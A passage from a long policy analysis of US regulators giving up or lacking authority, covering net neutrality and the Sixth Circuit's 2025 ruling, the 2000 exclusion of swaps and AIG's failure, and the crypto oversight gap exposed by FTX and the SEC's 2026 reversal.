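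In June, with the pledge about to expire, Pai asked the companies to keep helping customers who were behind on their bills and asked Congress for legislation. Congress created a $3.2 billion broadband subsidy in December, and households could first apply for it in May 2021, more than ten months after the pledge ended. New Jersey Governor Phil Murphy had already used his emergency powers in April 2020 to forbid internet and telephone companies from disconnecting customers for non-payment.

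If the FCC had kept its Title II authority, the ban on unjust and unreasonable practices would have given it a plausible legal basis for an order like Murphy's, and it could have skipped public comments for good cause. But the commissioners who controlled the agency in 2020 had repealed the earlier rules because they disliked regulating broadband, and they would probably have asked for pledges anyway. The missing authority would have mattered more if a large provider had refused to sign the pledge or if a new majority had wanted to act.

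### The case that little was lost

Supporters of the repeal can point out that when home internet use jumped in March 2020, American networks carried the extra traffic with only a small and brief loss of speed. The FCC had predicted that net neutrality violations would be rare, finding in 2018 that "few tangible threats" to an open internet had arisen since 2008. The judges in *Mozilla* found that the challengers had done nothing to refute this.

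The judges did point out a flaw in the inference. Providers had been subject to some open internet restrictions, or under threat of them, for much of the previous two decades, so their good behaviour may partly have been a response to regulation. The judges found the FCC's failure to address this troubling but not serious enough to overturn the order.

Reclassification also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) jurisdiction over broadband again. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices but has no authority over common carriers, which broadband providers had been under Title II. It can punish a provider that breaks a public promise, but it generally acts after the harm, and the D.C. Circuit called the FCC's analysis of whether FTC enforcement would prevent blocking and throttling "anemic".

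Meanwhile, states including California, Washington and New York adopted net neutrality requirements, doing much of what the FCC had declined to do. One large state can come close to setting a national rule. When California's law took effect in 2021, AT&T stopped exempting favoured video services from customers' data limits throughout the country, explaining that the internet crosses state borders.

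That example shows that customers can be protected despite federal restraint, but AT&T chose to apply the change everywhere, and no official could have required it to. The company made the opposite choice in New York, where it stopped selling its wireless home internet service in January 2025, when the price cap took effect. State laws are an adequate substitute for federal rules when companies can comply in some places and not others without endangering anyone, but a poor one when everyone has to act together.

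### A court takes away the choice

In April 2024 the FCC, under a new administration, put broadband back in Title II and restored the net neutrality rules. Two months later the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so the agency had to defend its order as the best reading of the 1996 definitions. On 2 January 2025, in *In re MCP No. 185*, a unanimous three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit ruled against the agency, holding that broadband providers offer only an information service.

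The ruling depended on how the judges read the words "offering of a capability". The FCC said that websites such as Netflix process and store information, and that internet providers only connect people to them. The judges replied that an internet provider offers customers a capability for retrieving information by connecting them to Netflix, even if it doesn't process the information itself. The FCC objected that a telephone call also lets a person retrieve information from someone else, so this reading would exempt even telephone companies from Title II. The judges answered that "information" in the statute means something recorded in a medium, such as data on a computer, and not a thought spoken aloud.

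In a 1998 report to Congress, the FCC had described internet access as an information service, and for almost twenty years it did not classify internet providers as common carriers. The judges found this early and steady practice "especially useful" in working out what Congress meant. The agency's 1998 decision on telephone lines appeared to support the opposite reading, but the judges read it as covering only transmission, not internet access. The FCC's earlier restraint made its later claim of authority harder to defend, much as the FDA's denials did with tobacco, though it did not decide the case because the judges thought the text was plain.

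The 2018 repeal may have done more harm to the FCC's authority. When the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, it said that earlier rulings upholding specific agency actions would remain good law. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the FCC's 2015 order in 2016, and the Supreme Court had declined to review that decision. If the FCC had never repealed the order, opponents in 2024 would have had to challenge a rule that the courts had already approved, rather than a new one. The Sixth Circuit held that even *Brand X* did not bind it, because in that case the Supreme Court had approved the FCC's 2002 decision on cable, and the 2024 order was a different action. So an agency that repeals a rule can lose the protection of the rulings that upheld it, even if it later issues an almost identical one.

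The ruling means the FCC will have no general direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). The Congressional Research Service notes that a future commission could instead reclassify broadband again and persuade a different appeals court to uphold the change. But the current FCC chairman welcomed the ruling, and in August 2025 the advocacy groups that had defended the rules said they would not take the case to the Supreme Court.

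NRTC's *Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down FCC's Title II Order* reports that industry associations predicted more investment and innovation. The privacy group EPIC, in *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), instead regretted the loss of rules that would probably have stopped providers from selling customers' locations without their consent. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reports that state net neutrality laws remain in force. Providers therefore have permanent relief from the FCC, but they no longer have the federal agency most likely to protect them from state regulation.

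Congress could resolve this at any time. The Congressional Research Service lists bills from 2019 that would have written basic net neutrality rules into Title I without letting the FCC treat providers as common carriers, and a 2022 bill that would have put broadband in Title II. Congress passed none of them.

### The privacy rules that Congress struck down

Congress did act on one part of broadband policy, privacy, and its action made the restraint harder to undo. In October 2016 the FCC used its new Title II authority to adopt privacy rules for internet providers. The rules required providers to get a customer's consent before using or sharing sensitive data such as browsing history, precise location or health information. They also set data security standards and required providers to report breaches. Their legal basis was section 222 of the Communications Act, which protects the customers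 of telecommunications carriers.

Congress used the Congressional Review Act to repeal the FCC's broadband privacy rules before most of them took effect. The Senate voted 50 to 48 and the House 215 to 205, and President Trump signed the resolution on 3 April 2017. The act indefinitely bars the FCC from reissuing the rules "in substantially the same form", or issuing a new rule that is "substantially the same", unless a later law specifically authorises it.

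The act also does not define "substantially the same", and the answer can depend on whether a new rule is compared with all of the disapproved rule or only part of it. In December 2023 the FCC adopted a rule that required telephone companies to report a wider range of data breaches. The 2016 order had contained a similar requirement, among many others. Industry associations sued, arguing that Congress had already rejected this requirement and that the FCC could not bring it back. The FCC replied that Congress had disapproved the whole 2016 order, so the question was whether the new rule resembled the order as a whole.

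A different panel of the Sixth Circuit sided with the FCC in August 2025, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that a rule on breach reporting alone was not substantially the same as the 2016 order, a broad privacy code for broadband and telephone service. Judge Richard Griffin, who had written the net neutrality ruling in January, dissented. He objected that an agency could now restore a rejected package of rules one piece at a time.

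The majority's reading makes the bar much less severe for an agency that lost a large package of rules, because the agency can still reissue the most important parts separately. It helps less if the lost rule was short and had a single purpose, because there are no smaller parts to reissue. Any agency that tries also has to expect a lawsuit claiming that the new rule is too similar to the old one, and other appeals courts might agree with Griffin.

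The August ruling changed nothing in practice for broadband privacy. Section 222 protects only customers of telecommunications carriers, and internet providers have not counted as carriers for their broadband service since January 2025. Even if the FCC wrote a narrow privacy rule that the Congressional Review Act did not bar, it could not use section 222 to apply that rule to broadband service.

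## Derivatives: Congress puts a market outside regulators' reach

The FCC chose to give up its authority over broadband, whereas Congress took away regulators' authority over the market for over-the-counter derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. It is "over the counter" when two parties agree to it privately instead of trading it on a regulated exchange. One type, the credit default swap, resembles insurance on a loan. The seller collects a fee and promises to pay the buyer if a named company defaults on its debts. The buyer doesn't have to own any of those debts, so traders could also use the swaps to bet that a company would default.

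### An exemption the regulator could take back

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. In 1974 Congress gave it exclusive jurisdiction over contracts "in the character of" futures and, with some exceptions, required people to trade them on exchanges that the CFTC supervised. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* (Jickling, 2003) explains that the swaps banks began to sell in the 1980s fit that description, but the CFTC did not assert its jurisdiction over them.

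This unused power worried the banks. A court ruling that swaps were futures would have made them illegal, because nobody traded them on an exchange, and might have made contracts covering trillions of dollars unenforceable. In 1992 Congress let the CFTC grant exemptions from its own statute. The next year the agency exempted swaps between large institutions, as long as the parties negotiated the terms individually and did not use an exchange or a clearing house (a central body that guarantees both sides of a trade). The agency kept its powers against fraud and market manipulation.

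The result was much like the forbearance the FCC could have used for broadband. The CFTC left the market almost alone but could tighten the exemption with a new rule if something went wrong.

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), chaired by Brooksley Born, asked the public whether it should change how it regulated over-the-counter derivatives. Its concept release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), sought comments before any rule was proposed, on subjects including capital, record-keeping, reporting and the registration of dealers. The agency noted that the market had grown enormously since 1993 and that several users had suffered large, well-publicised losses. It also wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind", that the existing exemptions remained in force, and that any new obligations would apply only to later contracts.

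### From a request for comments to a ban

Despite these assurances, some traders feared that the CFTC, by asking how to regulate swaps, was implying that swaps were futures. The U.S. Treasury proposed a moratorium that would bar the agency from issuing a rule restricting swaps, or even a policy statement. Born opposed a similar bill in the House, warning in her *Testimony Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998) that it would stop the agency from acting in "market or other emergencies".

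That autumn Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very large derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate's agriculture committee, later told a Senate hearing that he and his House counterpart requested a study of the market because of this and because the CFTC seemed ready to regulate it alone. Congress meanwhile used a spending law to limit the agency's power to make rules on swaps until 30 March 1999.

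The study came from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and bonds. Born had left the CFTC by then, and her successor signed the study. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the four unanimously advised Congress to exclude most privately negotiated swaps from the CFTC's statute and from state gambling laws. They found "no compelling evidence of problems" that would justify regulating such swaps under that statute. The users were sophisticated, and most dealers belonged to groups that bank or securities regulators already supervised. The officials also thought legal certainty would keep the business from moving abroad and let clearing houses develop, which could stop one firm's failure from spreading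 to others.

The officials wrote that the market might need regulation later, and promised to keep watching it. They also noticed that a few dealers belonged to companies outside banking and securities regulation, "such as insurance companies". Because these dealers were a small part of the market, the officials proposed no legislation about them and recommended continued monitoring.

But where the CFTC already had an exemption, they recommended an exclusion, which only Congress could revise.

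### What the 2000 act took away

Members of Congress introduced the final version of the *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* on 14 December of that year. Six days later Congress folded it into a large spending bill, and President Clinton signed it on 21 December. It restricted three sets of officials:

| Who | What the act stopped them doing | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC | Applying almost any part of its statute to individually negotiated swaps between large parties, except on farm products | Regulate exchanges, and any clearing house that registered with it |
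| SEC | Requiring registration of swaps based on securities, or setting reporting and record-keeping rules to prevent fraud | Bring cases after a fraud |
| States | Applying gambling and "bucket shop" laws to the excluded swaps | Enforce general antifraud laws |

Bucket shops took bets on prices without buying anything on the customer's behalf. New York made running one a felony after the financial panic of 1907, and other states passed similar laws. Traders feared that a court might apply these laws to swaps.

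The act removed both the powers over these swaps that the CFTC had chosen not to use and the fraud and manipulation powers it had kept in 1993. Congress expressly preserved the agency's emergency powers over exchanges but made no emergency exception for the excluded swaps. Born had warned of this gap when the proposed bar was temporary, and the bar in the act had no end date.

Congress barred the SEC from requiring, recommending or even suggesting that anyone register a swap based on securities. If a company registered one voluntarily, the registration had no effect.

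Congress could have removed most of the legal doubt without excluding swaps from the CFTC's authority. Another section of the act protects a swap between eligible parties from being void merely because it fails to meet the terms of an exemption. That section would have largely protected existing contracts while the CFTC kept its power to set rules for new ones. Swaps on individual shares would have needed a further clause, because the law banned futures on single shares and the CFTC could not waive the ban. But traders also worried that the agency would impose new rules, and only an exclusion prevented that.

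The act came close to pure deregulatory preemption, which members of Congress have recently proposed for state AI laws. It left one gap, because states regulate insurance, and a swap that compensates a bondholder for an actual loss looks a lot like an insurance policy. New York's insurance department could have claimed jurisdiction over such swaps but did not. In 2000 the industry asked the department only about swaps that paid out whether or not the buyer had lost anything, and the department answered that these were not insurance. Eric Dinallo, who later ran the department, called this a "very carefully crafted question" in his *Testimony to the United States Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry* (2008). Traders treated the answer as covering every credit default swap, and the department did not correct them.

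### What officials could not see when AIG failed

A subsidiary of American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, sold credit default swaps covering almost half a trillion dollars of debt. Its heaviest losses came from roughly $80 billion of these, which covered securities backed largely by home loans. The contracts required AIG to hand over collateral as the insured debt lost value or as its own credit rating fell. On 15 September 2008 the rating agencies downgraded AIG, its customers demanded collateral at once, and it did not have enough cash or easily sold assets to pay them.

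An insurer has to hold reserves against the policies it sells, but no regulator required AIG to hold reserves against its swaps. Officials also could not work out how AIG's bankruptcy would affect everyone else. Dinallo, who took part in the rescue talks, testified that officials had "no idea" how many swaps other firms had written on AIG itself, or which firms had written them. Estimates of the whole market ran as high as $62 trillion, several times the private debt it was supposed to insure. That figure counts the face value of the debt covered, often several times over, and far exceeds what sellers could have lost. Weeks after the rescue, according to American Banker's *N.Y. Official*, Dinallo said officials still did not know how many credit default swaps existed.

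The law allowed the Federal Reserve to lend in an emergency, and on 16 September it agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Federal commitments to the company eventually reached about $182 billion. The government had recovered the money by the end of 2012, with a profit of about $23 billion. Officials could legally rescue one seller, but they had no legal basis for ordering all sellers to disclose their positions or set money aside.

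That month, the SEC temporarily banned investors from betting against the shares of more than 700 companies. As Dinallo pointed out, nobody stopped them from betting against the same companies with credit default swaps. Restricting those bets might not have helped, since later studies found that the ban on betting against shares did little to support prices and made trading more expensive. Still, the SEC had the authority to decide whether to intervene in the stock market, and it had no such authority over the swaps market.

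New York was the first to try to fill the gap that Congress had left. On 22 September Governor David Paterson announced that from January the state would regulate swaps as insurance when the buyer owned the underlying debt. The next day the SEC's chairman asked Congress for authority over the whole market. New York could act within days because it only had to reinterpret its own insurance law, but its rules would have covered only some swaps. Dealers argued that traders would move elsewhere. In November, with federal officials promising to act, Dinallo told Congress that the state would "delay indefinitely" its plan, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Empire State Waits On Federal CDS Moves* (2008).

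### Congress restores the authority

Within weeks, Congress passed a financial rescue law, but Congress did not restore authority over swaps until the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. That act repealed the main exclusions and divided the market between the CFTC and the SEC. It required dealers to register, hold capital, collect collateral and report their trades to central databases. It also required standardised swaps to go through clearing houses. The 2000 act had permitted clearing houses, but few traders had used them by early 2003, according to Jickling.

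Dodd-Frank also barred states from regulating swaps as insurance, so New York could no longer take that approach. Like the 2000 act, it preempted state law, but this time Congress replaced the state requirements with federal ones.

After Congress passed the statute, the agencies had to write the rules. The CFTC's chairman was still reporting on that work in May 2012, in *Testimony Before the US Senate Committee on Banking, Housing and Urban Affairs* (Gensler 2012), at a hearing that also covered JPMorgan Chase's trades in credit derivatives. The first clearing requirements took effect in March 2013, more than four years after AIG failed.

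### Would regulators have used the power?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, split over how much any of this mattered. Six of its ten members concluded in January 2011 that the 2000 act was "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". They argued that AIG could sell so much protection only because nobody made it hold capital against its promises. Gensler had worked at the Treasury when Congress passed the act, but he told the commission that derivatives had "played a central role" among many causes (Gensler, 2010, *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*). Born, by then a commissioner, voted with the majority and later blamed decades of deregulation and of failure to regulate new financial markets (Born, 2013). The campaign group Better Markets (2025) goes further and says the act "laid the legal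 foundation for the explosion."

The other four commissioners disagreed. Three of them thought it too simple to blame the crisis on too little regulation. They emphasised a credit bubble that had also inflated in Europe, where the 2000 act did not apply. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed federal housing policy.

Several facts support the dissenters. Interest-rate swaps, by far the largest part of the unregulated market, did not cause the crisis. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt the day before AIG's rescue, but when traders settled the credit default swaps on it, the sellers owed a net total of only about $5 billion. Because AIG owned a savings bank, the federal Office of Thrift Supervision already oversaw the whole group and could have challenged its risk-taking, but did not do so effectively. AIG's state-regulated life insurers also lost about $20 billion on investments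 in mortgage securities.

The CFTC also probably would not have regulated credit default swaps if it had kept its authority. Born's successor had joined the other regulators in asking Congress for the exclusion. Credit default swaps were then such a small business that the Working Group did not list them among the main types of derivative, so even Born's questions had not been mainly about them. The dissenters are probably right that keeping the old law would not by itself have prevented AIG's failure.

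The loss of authority probably mattered more once trouble had started. When the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008, it became urgent to know who owed what to whom. If the 1993 exemption had still been in force, the CFTC could have issued an interim rule requiring swap dealers to report their positions, although opponents might have contested its jurisdiction in court. Bank supervisors could question the banks they oversaw, but no federal agency could require the same records from everyone who traded swaps. A reporting rule that spring could have shown officials which firms would lose money if AIG went bankrupt, six months before they had to decide whether to save it. It would have come too late to limit AIG's losses, because the company had stopped writing most of its riskiest swaps by early 2006.

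## Crypto: agencies without clear authority before and after the collapse of FTX

Congress took away regulators' authority over swaps, but no federal agency had clear authority over most of the cryptocurrency market to begin with. The SEC claimed authority over a large part of that market anyway, mostly through lawsuits, and has given up much of that claim since 2025.

### A market between two regulators

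Crypto tokens are units of value that a network of computers records on a shared ledger. Most buyers use online exchanges and hope the price will rise. If a token is a security, like a share or a bond, the SEC has extensive powers. Whoever issues it must normally register the offering and disclose their finances, and the exchanges that list it must register too, as the Congressional Research Service's *SEC Issues Crypto Guidance as Congress Considers Market Structure Legislation* explains.

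Tokens that are not securities usually count as commodities, like wheat or gold. The CFTC regulates derivatives based on commodities, but it has little power over the spot market, where people buy the commodity itself. It can sue for fraud or manipulation there, but Congress never gave it the power to make a spot exchange register, open its books or keep customers' money separate from its own. This gap mattered more once the buyers were members of the public rather than mostly grain merchants and oil companies.

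The dividing line between the two agencies comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, about a company that sold strips of orange grove and offered to tend the trees for the buyers. The Court held that this was an "investment contract", and therefore a security, because people were putting money into a common enterprise and expecting profits from the efforts of others. A token that a start-up sells to fund its product fits this description well, but Bitcoin doesn't, because no company runs it. Thousands of tokens fall somewhere in between, and a token's legal status can change over time.

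### A speech and six years of lawsuits

The SEC applied the *Howey* test to crypto in a 2017 report on an investment scheme called The DAO, and concluded that its tokens were securities. In June 2018 William Hinman, who ran the SEC division that oversees companies' disclosures, gave a speech about ether, one of the most heavily traded tokens. He set aside how its creators had first raised money and said that "current offers and sales of Ether are not securities transactions". According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Latham & Watkins Discusses SEC Official’s Analysis of Digital Assets as Securities* (2018), he reasoned that a token is probably not a security once buyers are no longer investing in a central enterprise.

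The speech was neither a rule nor an official position of the SEC, but the law firm Seward & Kissel calls it one of the few pieces of concrete guidance the agency ever gave. In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple, a payments company, for raising more than $1.3 billion by selling a token called XRP without registering it. Ripple replied that it had no fair warning that XRP was a security, and asked for the SEC's internal emails about Hinman's speech to support this defense.

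The SEC resisted releasing the emails about Hinman's speech. It had described the speech as his personal opinion, but then argued that the emails were privileged because he had taken legal advice from SEC lawyers. The judge handling the dispute accused the agency of hypocrisy and ordered it to hand them over. *Were Ripple's long-awaited Hinman emails a smoking gun or a 'nothingburger'?* (Schwartz, 2023) reports that the emails showed a divided agency whose staff acknowledged a "regulatory gap", but were not the bombshell Ripple's supporters had hoped for.

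In July 2023 the trial judge ruled that Ripple's sales to institutions had broken securities law, and she rejected the company's fair-notice defence for those sales. She found that its sales to the public through exchanges had not broken the law, because those buyers could not know whether their money was going to Ripple.

By then Gary Gensler, who had run the CFTC after the financial crisis, chaired the SEC. According to the law firm Akin Gump, he said publicly that almost every token except bitcoin was a security. Yet in May 2021, a few weeks into the job, he had told a House committee that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at either agency. When the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American exchange, in June 2023 for failing to register, Coinbase's lawyers emphasized his earlier statement.

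Coinbase also argued that the major questions doctrine ruled out the SEC's reading of the law. Judge Katherine Failla largely ruled for the SEC in March 2024, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *Ruling for SEC Clears Path for Continued Litigation in SEC v. Coinbase* (2024). She found that the agency had given fair notice through written guidance and earlier cases (Fortune, 2024). She also found that the crypto industry, though sizeable, "falls far short" of the economic and political significance the doctrine requires, as quoted by The Block.

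The SEC's earlier hesitation did not defeat its case against Coinbase, at least in the trial court. Hinman and Gensler had expressed only their personal views, over a few years, and Congress had passed no law in reliance on them. That was much weaker evidence against the agency's authority than the FDA's eighty years of denying that it could regulate tobacco.

### What the CFTC could see at FTX

At its peak, FTX was the world's third-largest crypto exchange by volume. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research, which was using FTX customers' money for its own trades. In November 2022, reports about Alameda's finances set off a rush of withdrawals. FTX stopped paying out and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November with a shortfall of about $8 billion. The collapse affected more than a million customers.

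Two months before FTX collapsed, CFTC chairman Rostin Behnam asked Congress for the power to regulate spot exchanges (*Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam Regarding the Legislative Hearing to Review S.4760*, 2022). On 1 December, after the collapse, he testified that the CFTC learned of misconduct in the spot market only through a referral or a whistleblower (*Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Agriculture*, 2022). The agency had still brought more than 60 crypto cases since 2014, with about $820 million in penalties, but he said a case comes too late for a victim of fraud.

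The CFTC did supervise one part of FTX. LedgerX, a small derivatives exchange and clearing house that FTX had bought, had been registered with the agency since 2017. The CFTC required it to keep customers' property separate, hold enough capital to cover a year's running costs and have an outside accountant audit its tokens every year. LedgerX did not go bankrupt, and its customers' property was not diverted. FTX reported that LedgerX held more cash than all of the bankrupt FTX companies combined.

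The rules that protected LedgerX kept the other FTX companies from reaching its customers' money, but gave the CFTC no authority to examine the companies themselves. FTX was also asking the CFTC to expand LedgerX's licence, and Behnam told senators that he and his team had met Bankman-Fried's team ten times in fourteen months about the request, according to the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Why Congress Needs to Act* (2024). The agency was legally obliged to consider the application, but it had no legal right to ask FTX's main business where its customers' money was.

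Other regulators had more power, with mixed results. On 10 November the Bahamian securities commission froze the assets of FTX's local company and asked a court to appoint a liquidator. The same day, Japan's financial regulator ordered FTX's Japanese subsidiary to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. Cyprus and Australia suspended FTX licences. In the United States, California opened an investigation, and Texas was already investigating FTX's interest-paying accounts. New York had required crypto companies to have a special licence since 2015. FTX never got one, so its American exchange did not serve New Yorkers.

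| Part of FTX | Who supervised it before the collapse | What happened to customers |
|---|---|---|
| FTX.com, the main exchange, run from the Bahamas | Bahamian securities commission, through a local company | Lost access to their money; repayments began in 2025 |
| FTX US, the American spot exchange | States, mainly through money-transmission licences | Lost access to their money; repayments began in 2025 |
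| LedgerX | CFTC | Kept access to their property |
| FTX Japan | Japan's Financial Services Agency, which required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate | Could withdraw again from February 2023 |

### Would a spot-market law have stopped it?

Senator Debbie Stabenow, who chaired the committee, said her bill would have made FTX's conduct illegal and could have prevented the losses. Behnam agreed that the bill would have prohibited the conduct. Senator John Boozman asked whether the CFTC could have limited the damage with its existing powers if FTX.com had been a registered American exchange, and Behnam said no.

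The claim is too strong. Taking customers' money was already a crime, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023 under ordinary criminal law. A new statute could have added routine checks that might have caught him earlier, but it would have reached mainly FTX US, because FTX.com was based abroad and officially closed to Americans. Behnam and Boozman argued that a proper American framework would draw exchanges back to the United States. Perhaps it would, but companies that moved abroad to avoid rules may not return for them. Bankman-Fried also lobbied for the bill, which suggests that he did not expect it to expose him or that he hoped to shape it.

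Authority alone is also not enough. The Bahamian commission had registered FTX's local company in 2021 and did not discover the fraud. The two units whose customers fared best had regulators who enforced one specific rule, that customers' property must stay separate. These are only two units, and LedgerX was small and held far less money for Bankman-Fried to take. Still, they suggest that the power the CFTC lacked would have been worth having, provided it included inspections.

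The SEC could arguably have acted without any new law. Under Gensler's reading of existing law, many of the tokens on FTX US were securities and the exchange should have registered. But the agency enforced this view one lawsuit at a time, and it did not sue FTX until after the collapse. Its doubtful legal basis thus slowed it down, while the CFTC had no legal basis for supervising spot trading in crypto.

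### The SEC withdraws its claim

In January 2025, a day after President Trump's inauguration, the SEC's acting chairman set up a task force to rethink the agency's approach to crypto. On 27 February the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims again. It later dropped its cases against two other exchanges, Kraken and Binance, on the same terms. The Coinbase dismissal also ended the case before an appeals court could rule on Failla's decision.

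That day SEC staff also published a statement that memecoins, which are tokens inspired by internet jokes or celebrities, are not securities. The staff reasoned that people buy them for entertainment and that their prices depend on supply and demand, not on anyone's management of a business. The statement was a weak form of disclaimer because the SEC describes such staff statements as having no legal force, and its commissioners neither approved nor disapproved this one.

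The commissioners themselves then took a firmer position on 17 March 2026, when they issued *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), an interpretation to which the CFTC added its own guidance. It sorts tokens into five categories. Digital commodities, such as bitcoin, get their value from a working network and from supply and demand. Digital collectibles include memecoins and online artworks. Digital tools are tokens that people buy to use. These three types are not securities in themselves, but digital securities, such as shares in token form, are. Stablecoins, which are designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar, may or may not be securities.

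The agencies named sixteen tokens as digital commodities, including XRP (the token in the Ripple case) and the tokens of the Solana and Cardano networks, which the SEC had called securities when it sued Coinbase. A footnote adds LBRY Credits, whose issuer had shut down after losing to the SEC in court.

The SEC's reversal was only partial. A company can still sell a digital commodity through an investment contract, for example by promising buyers that it will build the network that will make the token valuable. Securities law then applies until the company keeps its promises or clearly fails to. So the SEC can still police companies that raise money by selling tokens. The claim it gave up mostly concerned the later trading of those tokens on exchanges.

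That is the same market the CFTC cannot supervise. The agencies wrote that the interpretation does not alter the statutory authority of either one, so the CFTC gained no power over the tokens the SEC had given up. Under their stated reading of the law, neither agency can now inspect an exchange that lists only digital commodities and offers no derivatives.

Exchanges can voluntarily bring spot crypto trading under federal supervision. The SEC (2025) announced in September that SEC and CFTC staff saw nothing in current law to stop exchanges already registered with either agency from listing some spot crypto products. Customers there would trade on a supervised exchange. But a company like FTX could choose not to register, and an agency gains little emergency power from a system that the riskiest companies can avoid.

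### Congress legislates on stablecoins but not on exchanges

Congress filled part of the gap with the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025. The act requires issuers of dollar stablecoins to hold a dollar in cash or other safe assets for each dollar of tokens. Under the act, a stablecoin from an approved issuer is neither a security nor a commodity, which removes it from the authority of both the SEC and the CFTC. The law that excluded swaps in 2000 was similar in that respect, but this time Congress put bank regulators in charge and allowed states to supervise smaller issuers, so officials have a legal basis for acting if a stablecoin runs into trouble. Removing the SEC's and CFTC's authority did little harm here because the same statute gave authority to other regulators.

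The Trump administration asked Congress to do something similar for spot exchanges. Its July 2025 report recommended giving the CFTC express power to write rules for the spot market in tokens that are not securities, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The House passed a bill to do so, the CLARITY Act, that month. The Senate's version would have divided oversight of the industry between the SEC and the CFTC, with most of it going to the CFTC, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Critics objected that the CFTC is much smaller than the SEC and that the industry preferred it for that reason. Executives denied this.

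On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on ending debate on whether to take up the CLARITY Act, short of the 60 votes needed (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of the bill's main sponsors, kept pressing for it, but in mid-November it was still unclear whether it could pass before a new Congress takes over in January (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). If it does not, its sponsors will have to start again. Four years after FTX failed, the CFTC still lacks the power that Behnam asked for.

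### How much a future SEC has lost

Critics of the SEC's reversal argue that it will weaken a later commission that wants to regulate crypto exchanges. In principle, that commission could quickly undo the 2026 interpretation. The SEC issued it without first seeking public comment, which interpretive releases do not require, according to Proskauer's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets*, and a new majority could replace it the same way. The interpretation does not bind judges, and it leaves open how state securities laws apply, according to Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026). Judges will apply *Howey* whatever the SEC's position, and because the agency has now argued both sides, neither of its readings is likely to carry much weight under *Loper Bright*.

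The critics have a stronger argument about past conduct. Ripple based a defence on a speech by one official. A company sued in 2029 for listing XRP in 2027 could cite a formal statement by the commissioners that named the token, so it would have a far better claim that it had no warning. A new commission could probably change what companies must do from then on, but it would struggle to punish them for what they did while the interpretation was in force. It also could not revive the cases that the SEC dropped with prejudice.

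The argument that won the Coinbase case may also weaken as the market grows. Failla thought crypto too small to raise a major question. Boozman later told a U.S. Senate hearing that the market was worth more than $3.5 trillion and that roughly 55 million Americans own or use crypto. If an agency waits for an industry to grow before regulating it, judges may by then consider the industry large enough to require a clearer statute.

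Supporters of the reversal argue, with some good evidence, that the SEC should never have claimed so much authority. Coinbase petitioned the agency in 2022 to write rules saying which tokens were securities, and the SEC refused. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the agency had not adequately explained its refusal. Judges in the same New York courthouse disagreed about whether selling tokens on an exchange counted as selling securities. When both agencies sued Binance in 2023, the CFTC called one of the company's stablecoins a commodity and the SEC called it a security. Companies could reasonably say that nobody had told them the rules, and the SEC's approach had not protected FTX's customers.

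They also argue that a clear statute would be a better basis for regulation than a test from a 1946 case about orange groves. Ryan VanGrack, Coinbase's vice chair, told NPR that people who hate crypto should want it regulated as much as people who love it. A clear statute would be better, and the stablecoin law shows that Congress can pass one. But the SEC gave up its claim to authority over exchanges before Congress had replaced it, and the bill to do so then failed in the Senate. If the SEC had continued its lawsuits until a law passed, the companies would have faced more uncertainty, but officials would have had at least a contested power to use if another exchange failed.

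The order still leaves the industry with a reason to seek legislation. The Congressional Research Service has warned that each new administration can reverse guidance, according to FindKnowDo's *CRS Highlights Unsettled Crypto Policy Issues*, so companies that want lasting protection need a statute. The bill's opponents blocked it because they thought its rules were far too lenient. As a result, the industry operates under lenient guidance that a later commission can withdraw, rather than a lenient statute that only Congress could change. But blocking the bill also means that, for now, no federal agency can inspect an exchange like FTX US before its customers' money disappears.

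## Internet governance: the tax moratorium, Section 230 and the end of US oversight of domain names

Crypto fell between two agencies partly by accident, but much of American internet policy came from a deliberate decision to keep governments out. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. In 1998 it barred states from taxing internet access, a ban that was meant to be temporary. That year the Commerce Department also handed the management of domain names to a private non-profit, which it oversaw under a contract that it let lapse in 2016. Enough time has passed to see whether the tax ban ended and what happened when officials wanted the missing powers back.

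### A three-year moratorium that became permanent

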